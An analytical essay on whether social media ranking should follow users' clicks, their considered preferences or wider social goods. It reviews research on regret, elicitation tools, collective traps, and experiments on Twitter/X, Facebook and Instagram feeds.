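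Habit undermines the assumption that users choose to use an app. Someone who opens an app every time they step into a lift has not compared it with anything else they could do. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of predicting regretted sessions from context and wearable sensors, treats regret as making this comparison too late, when the user weighs what the session gave them against what they could have had instead. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so an app that is bad for its users eventually loses them. Habit removes that safeguard. If people open the app without deciding to, the platform can go on recording long sessions that leave them worse off.

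Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who argue for replacing today's recommenders with ones built on language models, add that people can choose only among the options they notice. Someone who disapproves of the outrage in their feed may engage with it partly because they see nothing better, so more self-control would not help them much.

### The case for trusting choices

A defender of engagement can reply that people's stated wants may be no more reliable a guide, because they are often aspirational. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, recall that one of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs and ordered "Lawrence of Arabia", which lasts nearly four hours, then returned it unwatched four months later. They conclude that recommending only the worthiest items would fail, because users would ignore the recommendations and do something more tempting.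 In their model, even a rating reflects both an item's lasting value and its immediate appeal, though it gives more weight to lasting value than the original choice did.

Survey answers are also scarce. Kleinberg and colleagues say there are orders of magnitude fewer of them than behavioural records, and people may give answers that flatter themselves. Kim and colleagues gave each participant ten coins to divide among posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more. They may have wanted reliable content but lacked the self-control to act on that preference, or they may have given coins to make a good impression while their clicks showed what they really wanted. The experiment cannot determine which explanation is right, partly because participants had one minute for the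 clicking task and were told to react instinctively, which favours impulse.

Another objection is that overriding users' choices is paternalistic. A nurse who comes home from a night shift and watches forty minutes of people falling off trampolines has not necessarily made a mistake. If a company showed her a lecture on monetary policy instead, because that is what she would "really" prefer, she could reasonably object, provided that her viewing harmed no one else. The two-system model does not answer this objection, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. A man who plans to read Proust but watches football every evening may actually prefer football and be wrong about himself when he plans.

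This is a good objection to platforms that decide what is best for their users. It is a weaker defence of engagement-optimised ranking, because a company that ranks by engagement also makes choices for its users, such as how many likes a reply is worth.

### Asking for a judgement instead of replacing it

A platform that ranks trampoline videos lower because its staff think them worthless can be accused of paternalism, since it replaces the nurse's judgement with its own. That objection doesn't apply if the platform asks her whether she wants fewer, does what she says and lets her change her mind, because it is then relying on her judgement.

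Users who cannot tell an algorithm what they want have to influence it by declining what it recommends. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-system model to these users. For example, a person may want calm music while working but also love a particular singer, whose songs are distracting and would keep them listening for longer. Skipping the singer gives the algorithm information about what they want, but they miss a song they would have enjoyed. This sacrifice benefits only people who look far enough ahead, and the algorithm in effect shapes everyone else's behaviour to suit its own objective. Shirali shows that a button which takes a little effort to use and gives nothing in return can greatly reduce the foresight required. Because objecting this way takes effort, the button also partly answers the complaint that people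 can state preferences without giving anything up.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that asking people what they want can produce feeds they like better. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48 per cent of the time and a baseline feed 29 per cent of the time. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that occasionally asks people questions while they watch YouTube Shorts. Over ten days, videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3 per cent of their feeds, compared with 20.3 per cent for a group who had to adjust their preferences without being prompted. The trial had only 15 participants, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

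One weakness of the reply is that most people do not volunteer their judgement. Participants left to their own initiative refined their preferences 0.14 times each on average, compared with 11.5 times for those whom the software prompted. A platform therefore has to predict most users' judgement from the answers of the few who give it. Predicting judgement is a better aim than predicting clicks, but the platform is still guessing on the user's behalf.

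How people are asked also matters. When *Social Media Feed Elicitation* used a structured form instead of the interview, 33 per cent preferred the resulting feed and 28 per cent the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compass goes further and suggests preferences. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may propose a rule to avoid video games. The user can refuse, but the software determines when the suggestion appears and how it is worded.

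Some users have no settled judgement. Participants told Kim and colleagues that many people lack strong preferences, or feel liberal one day and something else the next. Even a firm answer may depend on when users are asked. According to *Before You Scroll Again*, people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. A survey sent an hour after a session may therefore make scrolling look worse than one sent a year later.

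Finally, someone has to decide what happens when a user asks for fewer game clips and then watches them for an hour. Compass follows the request. It removes and inserts videos, and sends YouTube simulated viewing behaviour to bring the recommendations back in line with what the user asked for. For a person who installed the extension and can delete it, this is much like setting an alarm clock. A platform that did this to every user by default would be much more like the company with the lecture on monetary policy.

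## Whether ranking should answer to social goods as well as to users

A nurse who unwinds with trampoline videos can reasonably object to anyone who wants to improve her feed, provided that her viewing harms no one else. But much of what people do on social media affects others. When a woman replies angrily to a post about her town's schools, she may help push it into her neighbours' feeds. The head teacher of one of those schools will have to deal with the parents who read the post, even if she has no account herself.

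Economists call such an effect an externality: a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, as factory smoke falls on the people next door. The moral case for taking externalities into account in ranking has six steps:

1. Ranking allocates attention.
2. The allocation affects people who did not choose it.
3. Engagement scores leave those effects out.
4. Whoever controls the ranking can foresee at least some of the effects and can change the ranking.
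5. Anyone who can foresee and change how their actions affect people who did not choose those effects has a duty to weigh them.
6. So the companies that control ranking have a duty to weigh its effects on the public.

A company can weigh an effect and still decide to accept it. It would have to consider the head teacher's bad week, but it could conclude that open argument about schools was worth it.

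### Testing the steps

In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar compares a platform to a noticeboard outside a village shop. The board gives every notice a bigger audience by gathering readers in one place, but a ranked feed also carries particular notices to particular people. The feed does not fully control attention, because users can scroll past posts and choose whom to follow. *Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026) cites a finding that the top 20 per cent of Twitter users had more than 96 per cent of all followers. Because users decide whom to follow, ranking cannot be the only cause of that concentration. Still, a screen has room for only a few posts, and ranking one higher pushes others down.

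Ranking affects people who did not choose it, but every newspaper also affects people who do not read it, so the argument needs effects that are serious. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Lazar explains how trivial acts could combine to cause serious harm. A thousand people each have a button that gives them a small reward and has a one in a thousand chance of drowning a man in a tank. If they all press, he has about a 63 per cent chance of dying, although almost every press does nothing. In a variant, each press adds a litre of water, and he drowns once there are more than 700 litres. Hundreds of people "liking" a cruel remark about someone may cause harm in a similar way. It would be absurd to ban each of them, so Lazar holds the platform responsible because, like the tank, it combines their separate clicks into one harm. The example shows how such harms are possible but not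 how common they are, and researchers have found mixed evidence on the political effects of feeds.

The value model adds up one user's predicted reactions to a post, which do not include the head teacher's distress. Users cannot easily supply the missing information either. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* that someone may want public debate to support democracy, but no click on a single post expresses that wish. Facebook's "downstream MSI" did count other people's reactions, but only as more engagement. Engagement scores therefore leave out effects on outsiders, but a whole ranking system need not, because real systems also contain quality scores and demotion rules that may account for some of these effects. A company that defends itself by pointing to its demotion rules has already accepted that it should weigh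 the effects, and is arguing about how well it does so.

It is easy to change a ranking but harder to foresee the results. Brown notes that a company can count a comment as ten likes one month and five the next. According to its former head of product, X knew that angry replies were bringing users more ragebait, but a company can know what users will see without knowing how it will affect a town. The usual A/B test is badly suited to measuring that effect. If a new ranking makes a whole town angrier, the users who kept the old ranking get angrier too, and a comparison of the two groups may show no difference. The duty can therefore cover only what a company knows or could discover at reasonable cost.

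Brown argues that platforms have the duty because they contribute to the problem through their choice of weights and are in the best position to correct it. Being able to help would not be enough alone, since a rich stranger could also pay for the head teacher to take a holiday but has no duty to do so. The platforms' contribution matters more, and it is also what Facebook's defenders dispute most.

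### Collective traps

Some externalities fall on a platform's users as well as on outsiders. If most of a student's friends arrange their evenings on Instagram, her life without it is lonelier than it would be if Instagram did not exist. She may join for that reason alone, and so make things slightly worse for anyone who still stays off it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap. Let u(1, X) be what a person gains from using a platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what they gain from staying off it. Set u(0, 0), a world in which nobody uses it, at zero. For a free app, economists usually measure the benefit to a user as u(1, X) − u(0, X), which compares using the app with being left out. The benefit from the app's existence is u(1, X) − u(0, 0), or simply u(1, X). A user is in a trap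 when

u(0, X) < u(1, X) < 0

Using the app is better than being left out, but both are worse than a world without it.

In the summer of 2023 the researchers tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much users would need if all the other participating students at their university had been asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked users to choose between keeping things as they were and having all participating students, themselves included, deactivate. They also asked how much users would pay, or need to be paid, for the second option. The students knew that their answers could determine real payments.

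| | Average payment wanted to leave alone | Average payment wanted if others were also asked to leave | Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | Share of users who were better off if everyone left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | $39 | $24 | 60% |
| Instagram | $47 | $37 | $6 | 46% |

Taken at face value, the TikTok averages imply that u(1, X) is −$24 and u(0, X) is −$79. The average user would be $79 worse off as the only person without TikTok than on a campus where nobody had it. Students who did not use the platforms would on average pay even more than users to have everyone else leave, $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. General dislike of phones or technology companies does not explain these results, because students put a large positive value on the existence of map apps. *Product market traps in social media*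 (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that among users who wished the platforms did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok.

Users disagreed more than the averages show. The median Instagram user would still have wanted $10 to accept everyone leaving the platform, so the average is negative because some students disliked it intensely. When the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57 per cent of Instagram users and 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, which makes Instagram the bigger trap by this measure, although TikTok is the bigger one by the payments.

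Participants also selected themselves. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The study took place during the summer break, when students cannot easily replace online contact with meetings on campus.

No mass deactivation ever took place. The researchers had said they would carry one out if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, but on average only 7 per cent of undergraduates at these colleges belonged to the survey panel. They concede that this approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Respondents thought a mass Instagram deactivation had about a 45 per cent chance of happening, so most of them probably took the question seriously, but their answers are predictions about a month-long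 mass deactivation that nobody has experienced.

The experiment's most important limit for the argument about ranking is that students put a price on the platforms' existence, not on how they order posts. An Instagram that showed the newest posts first might leave people who don't use it out of just as many jokes and invitations. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that feeds and notifications may steer people towards whatever they would most regret missing, and that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who stay away. TikTok, for example, does not show comments to people without accounts. This incentive is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. It does support the narrower point that heavy use of a product does not prove that its users benefit from its existence.

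The figures also suggest that agreeing to leave together would not be enough. Students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok after everyone else had been asked to go, so each would be tempted to stay while the others kept their word. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media. Nomo would have to deal with this temptation, and it gives its founders a commercial interest in the idea that users are trapped.

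### Why satisfying every user is not enough

Even if a platform gave every user a feed that exactly matched their considered preferences, the result could still be bad for the public.

Suppose all 10,000 residents of a town use the same platform. Each would enjoy their week 3 units less if they read about the town council instead of football. Each reader makes the council slightly more careful with public money, which is worth 0.001 units to every resident. A reader therefore gives up 3 units to bring the town 10, but receives only 0.001 of those units personally. Even after careful thought, each resident will prefer a feed with no council news. Yet if everyone read the council news, each would gain 10 units and lose 3, ending up 7 units better off than if nobody read it.

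These numbers are invented, but nobody in the example is impulsive, addicted or misinformed. A better survey about their own feeds would only confirm that they want football. They would have to say instead what everyone's feed should contain, including their own.

Even asking that question would not protect people whom the majority is happy to hurt. If most residents thought it over and still enjoyed posts mocking a family of newcomers, a platform that followed their preferences perfectly would show them more such posts. Stray and colleagues argue more generally that a system devoted only to the well-being of individuals may leave society worse off. They say a recommender's designers should also consider the values of people who do not use it.

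### Objections and replies

**Companies have no authority to choose social values.** Nobody elected the people who run platforms, and their idea of the public good may be self-serving. According to reporting that Brown cites, Elon Musk had engineers alter Twitter's ranking in 2023 to promote his own posts to the entire user base. Lazar extends the worry to an imagined advanced AI that governs online communication wisely and fairly. People could still ask what gave it the right to rule. Users' agreement to the terms of service is a poor answer, because anyone who refuses loses access to the people on the platform, and non-users have agreed to nothing.

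This is a good reason to stop companies from pursuing grand visions of society, but they still have to think about harm. A factory owner has no authority to write the city's environmental policy, but must consider what the factory puts in the river. A company cannot avoid the question of harm by ranking for engagement, because giving replies a high weight also affects the public.

A goal presented as a social good can favour one side of a political dispute, even when it seems as widely shared as reducing hostility between groups. If a council is closing a library and opponents of the closure are furious, a feed that makes angry posts less prominent helps the council. Lazar has a similar doubt about asking people to argue politely in terms of the common good, since those who are already privileged usually find this easier. He would ask only for enough tolerance and trust that people can talk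 to one another and accept a decision they opposed.

Rules that ignore which side a post is on can also reduce the danger. Brown proposes "recommendation floors", which would guarantee each verified person a minimum audience for political posts, such as 500 recommended views for each of up to ten posts a week. The floor would be the same for the council and the library's defenders. But somebody would still have to decide which posts are political, and Instagram's 2024 definition of political content included "social topics", which could cover almost anything in the town. The objection is therefore still a reason to choose narrow aims, publish the rules, and ask whether supporters of a rule would accept it if it reduced their own side's readership.

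Some argue that ranking is protected expression. On this view, a company that orders posts is like a newspaper editor, and the state should not tell it what to put on the front page. *First Amendment Governance* describes a similar claim in the US Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where platforms argued that state laws dictating their moderation policies violated their freedom of expression. A related argument rests on property rights. Brown quotes Cohen and Cohen, who compare platforms to shopping malls whose owners may decide which political campaigners to let in.

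Both arguments are about what the law may force a company to do. An editor may have a legal right to print a front page that turns neighbours against one another and still be wrong to print it. The comparison with an editor strengthens the moral case, because a company that claims the feed as its own speech can hardly hold its users responsible for it.

As for compulsion, Brown replies that an owner's right to exclude people depends on what a place is for. A racist may legally keep people out of his living room, but not out of his café. Brown thinks large platforms are more like the café, because so much public debate takes place there and a blog that nobody visits is no substitute. Miller's *Amplified Speech* (2021) argues that free-speech law should also consider how large an audience a speaker reaches. A user whose post drops down the feed can still speak, so they lose less than a user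 the platform bans. That helps justify limits on amplifying users' posts, but it does not answer a company that regards the ranking as its own speech.

**Users share responsibility.** In *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, objected to critics who portray people as "powerless victims" of algorithms. He argued that companies should show people how ranking works and give them more control over it. The week it was published, Facebook made it easier to switch to a feed of favourite accounts or recent posts.

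Elinor Carmi, who researches people's understanding of data, replied that in most styles of tango one dancer leads and the other follows. *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user* (Carmi, 2021) drew on a British survey and focus groups in which most people did not feel confident changing their privacy settings, and those with less education understood less about how online services work. The research was about data more than ranking, but people who cannot manage privacy settings will probably struggle with ranking controls too.

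Clegg is right that users are not helpless, and a person who writes a cruel reply deserves blame for it. But that does not reduce the blame due to the company that shows the reply to 100,000 people. Lazar says governments must protect people's freedom even though the threats to it often come from other people. The head teacher took no part in the interaction between user and platform that Clegg compares to a tango. Clegg himself wrote that companies should take account of their products' "potential impact on society", so he accepted the argument's conclusion but disputed how much of the damage ranking had caused.

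**Long-run retention already rewards quality.** In *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, Clegg told Platformer that Facebook wanted people to be using its products in 10 or 20 years, so it had no reason to give them a "sugar rush" of polarising posts for 10 or 20 extra minutes. He added that advertisers dislike appearing beside unpleasant material, and several large ones had boycotted Facebook over hate speech the previous summer. By his figures, hate speech was down to seven or eight of every 10,000 pieces of content people saw.

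This argument has some merit. YouTube's watch time did recover after it demoted trashy videos, and a company that looks years ahead will treat its users better than one that looks a week ahead. But retention only reflects how a platform affects people who might leave it, so it misses the effects on the head teacher, who has no account. The student experiment also suggests that people can stay for years on a platform they would pay to be rid of, and a company that made absence more painful would see retention rise. Advertisers care what appears next to their advertisements, but a bitter though lawful quarrel about schools may not bother them if the advertisement appears three posts further down.

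### Who should choose the values

If companies have a duty to weigh social goods, someone must decide which goods count and how much. Leaving this to each company has practical advantages, because it holds the data, can change a ranking weight in an afternoon, and can act on harms to people who have no account. But the company also profits from engagement, and its owner can change the values without asking anyone.

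Letting each user choose avoids the arrogance and much of the partisanship. Participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* set the values for their own feeds. Lazar and colleagues go further and want personal recommenders, built on language models, that work outside the platforms. Earlier plans to let outside companies rank a platform's posts have largely stalled because platforms will not share behavioural data, but a recommender that reads the posts themselves would need much less of that data. Individual choice fails, however, in the town with the council news, because everyone would pick football, and those who enjoyed mocking the newcomers could ask for more of it.

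A representative public body, such as a panel of residents selected by lot, could answer the question about everyone's feed, and it could include people who never use the platform. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) argues that in public settings people form their values partly by deliberating about trade-offs, rather than arriving with fixed values for designers to collect. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) proposes that people affected by recommenders help design and evaluate them, and acknowledges that these people may need new tools, including performance measures that non-experts can use. Both papers are proposals. A panel would be slow, a company could ignore it, and it is hard to say who should sit on one for a global service. Clegg pointed out that nine in ten Facebook users live outside the United States.

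Law can bind an unwilling company. Clegg also called for new rules from "democratically elected institutions", though a company that favours this answer must still rank posts until those rules exist. Legislators have a better claim than Musk or Zuckerberg to decide for people who disagree. But Lazar warns that states are often the greatest threat to free communication, and a government that could set the weight on political posts would be tempted to set it in its own favour. Some legal tools also affect harmful and harmless posts alike. One is a tax on social media use, discussed by Bursztyn and colleagues, which might help non-users by making platforms smaller but harm the users who stay.

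It is safer for the law to settle how companies must decide on rankings than what people should see. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, makes platforms explain their recommenders and offer an alternative that does not rely on profiling. In the imaginary town, a law could require the company to consult a panel of residents and publish its response. The panel could ask for a little council news in every feed, and residents could still fill the rest with football. The company would have to turn the request into ranking weights and watch for harm the panel had not expected.

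## What audits and experiments find about existing engagement feeds

An audit compares the posts a feed shows someone with the posts the same person would have seen in another order. It can show that the feed contains more anger, but not whether it leaves people angrier with their neighbours a month later. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different feeds and question them afterwards.

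Most of these studies compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. The chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but past ranking still affects what it shows, because people discover some of the accounts they follow through ranked feeds.

### Anger and hostility on Twitter

In February 2023 a team led by Smitha Milli asked 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based timeline and covered the screen so that nobody read them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The team had registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance, so it could not pick out the most striking of its 26 outcomes afterwards.

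*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Tweets in the engagement-based timeline expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. Sadness and anxiety rose by about half as much as anger did overall. The political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 SD.

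The engagement-based timeline left readers slightly happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, since platforms keep the rankings that bring people back. The timeline's political tweets made readers feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side.

These findings would not show a conflict with users' wishes if people wanted angry tweets, so the team also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Users wanted tweets from the engagement-based timeline slightly more than those from the chronological timeline overall (by 0.06 SD), but among political tweets they preferred the chronological timeline's (by 0.18 SD).

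The team also worked out what each person would have seen if the ten tweets they most wanted had come first. That feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets by the reader's opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much as before towards the other. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by engagement ranking, so few polite tweets by opponents may have been available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

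The evidence that Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets is good, partly because the language model GPT-4 gave similar results when it rated the tweets' content. The evidence about readers covers only how they felt just after reading each tweet, and they had to rate even tweets they could normally have scrolled past. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

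Using the same data, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the engagement-based timeline, whichever party the reader supported. The advantage disappeared after they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Elon Musk had replied to or retweeted the account, and whether it was verified. Musk's account reached 94 of 376 participants in chronological order and 179 under the engagement ranking, which fits reports that he had engineers promote his posts the year the data were collected. These correlations suggest that a ranking system could favour one side without any rule about politics, but they do not prove that agitating posts caused the extra reach.

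Efstratiou and colleagues found, however, that the accounts people saw were divided more sharply along party lines in the chronological timeline than in the engagement-based one. Much of this division came from people's own choices about whom to follow.

### Posts that clash with users' values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeds with the values they say they hold, rather than asking them about individual tweets. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered questions based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the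 values each post expressed.

The researchers looked only at posts from accounts participants already followed, and examined which ones the ranking was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed. For each user, they ordered the 19 values by importance to that user and by how strongly the ranking promoted them, then calculated how well the two lists matched. A score of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. They made the same comparison for the posts users liked, reposted or replied to.

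| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that suited their values, but the ranking tended to promote the posts that suited them less. Across all users, the match between the ranking and their values was −0.15, a weak negative relationship. The ranking favoured posts about obeying rules, security and tradition over posts about caring, dependability and concern for nature. Users noticed only part of the mismatch, and on average they thought the ranking matched their values slightly.

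A second study by Epstein and colleagues again found a negative match for Democrats (−0.20), but a very slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The worse fit for Democrats therefore seems fairly reliable, while it is unclear whether Republicans had any mismatch. The promotion figures appear to be averages across all users. If so, the gap shows that the posts X generally promoted suited Republicans better, but not that X gave each Democrat a feed designed to provoke them.

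The proposed explanation is based on replies. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. X gave predicted replies a large weight, so a Democrat who argued with posts she disliked could have caused the system to show her more of them. This would affect Republicans less because the posts they replied to fitted their values a little better. The most popular posts on X also fitted Republicans' values better, so Democrats may simply have seen more posts to argue with.

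The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies, too few to say much about either party. No one tested whether changing the weight on replies improved feeds. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational and that he did not want to speculate too much about the party difference. X has since changed how it treats replies, so the figures describe its feed in 2024.

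A Stanford University summary, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the paper, reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper's data, users liked and reposted posts that matched their values, and did so far more often than they replied to posts.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run without the company's help, on whether X's feed changes opinions. In the summer of 2023, users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and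 the rest carried on as before. In all, 4,965 American users completed the final survey.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
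| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The differences between the first two columns are all statistically significant, and those between the last two are not. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved opinion in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions followed a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved opinion by 0.02 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

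Switching the algorithm on changed how people viewed the news, but not which party they identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap in warmth between a person's own political side and the other. The researchers' combined measure of party identification and affective polarisation changed by −0.004 SD.

According to data from the browser extension, conservative posts rose from 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed to 17.1 per cent of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32 to 33 per cent. Posts by news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent. The ranking promoted both conservative and liberal activists, but people who switched it on began to follow more activists only on the conservative side.

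Those follows may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Someone who follows a conservative activist they found through the ranked feed will still see his posts in the chronological one. The researchers checked what people's chronological feeds would have contained by the end of the experiment. Among those who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60 per cent.

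The two groups may instead have reacted differently because they were different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the difference between switching ranking on and switching it off remained. They could not match on traits they had not measured. A desire for control, for example, might lead someone to pick the chronological feed and also to react differently to a ranked one.

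The opinions of Democrats hardly moved, so the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. About 85 per cent of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, but the researchers could check this directly only for those who ran the extension. The results also depend on time and place, because X in 2023 had an owner with strong opinions and a user base known for being political. A feed that promoted both political sides equally might move people in both directions, or not at all.

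### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before this, the largest experiments on feeds had found no effect on political attitudes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran them with outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta claimed it had no authority to restrict or tamper with the findings, but according to Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, it was closely involved in shaping the research questions and design.

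*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The Twitter audit also found more unpleasantness in the ranked feed. But Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, reports no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

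A companion experiment removed reshared posts and did not detectably change beliefs or opinions either. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested whether echo chambers polarise people by showing some of 23,377 Facebook users less from sources that shared their politics. They surveyed people twice after the election, while the change was still in force, and concluded that such sources were common but did not polarise people. Facebook's ranking may not have been the reason people saw so much from like-minded sources. Solomon Messing notes in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that supplementary results from the chronological feed experiment show the ranking reduced political content from those sources.

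*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the project, reports an experiment that removed posts by repeat publishers of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure fell by about 70 per cent in the targeted feeds, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed, including belief in false claims. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation, describes the experiment in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

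Rizoiu calls this good science but points out how little the researchers could remove. On Facebook they removed about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day, because untrustworthy sources made up only 1.1 per cent of the median user's feed. But for the most exposed 2.5 per cent of users, such sources supplied roughly 60 per cent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. Their attitudes did not measurably change either, but the estimates for them are less precise. The researchers could also identify a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it at least twice.

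### The dispute over emergency measures

The experiments compared altered feeds with Facebook's usual ranking, but that ranking was changing. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. The chronological feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and its published report did not mention these changes.

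Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. After the election, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Much of that apparent advantage may therefore have come from the measures, and Facebook's ranking might have looked considerably worse in an ordinary month.

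Their estimate is rough. They rated news outlets, whereas the experiment had counted posts from anyone with repeated violations, and the drop they measured continues until March 2021. Other things also changed after the election, perhaps including the supply of false stories about it. Guess and colleagues had warned that another ranking system might give different results. Courthouse News reports that *Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a letter from the original researchers.

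The criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes. If the emergency measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that had unusually little of it. But nobody has shown that people's attitudes would have changed if the ranked feed had contained more. About 40 of the experiment's 91 days also came before election day, although the exact start dates of most of the measures are not public. The safest reading is that leaving Facebook's ranked feed in late 2020 did not detectably change people's politics. The experiment does not show whether the same would have been true in 2018, when the formula for "meaningful social interactions" was new.

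The dispute also revealed a weakness in all research of this kind. Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register their study plans in advance. A company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed during the study, and outsiders might never find out. Gauthier and colleagues avoided partnering with X, but they acknowledge that it could have changed its ranking during their seven-week study without their knowledge.

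### Why the results differ

The findings from Meta and X conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues switched off the ranked feed for people who were used to it and found no effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they did this on X. Opinions shifted only among people whose ranking was switched on, and the Meta experiment had no such group. A Facebook user who had spent years joining groups and following pages that the ranking suggested would have kept them all in the chronological feed.

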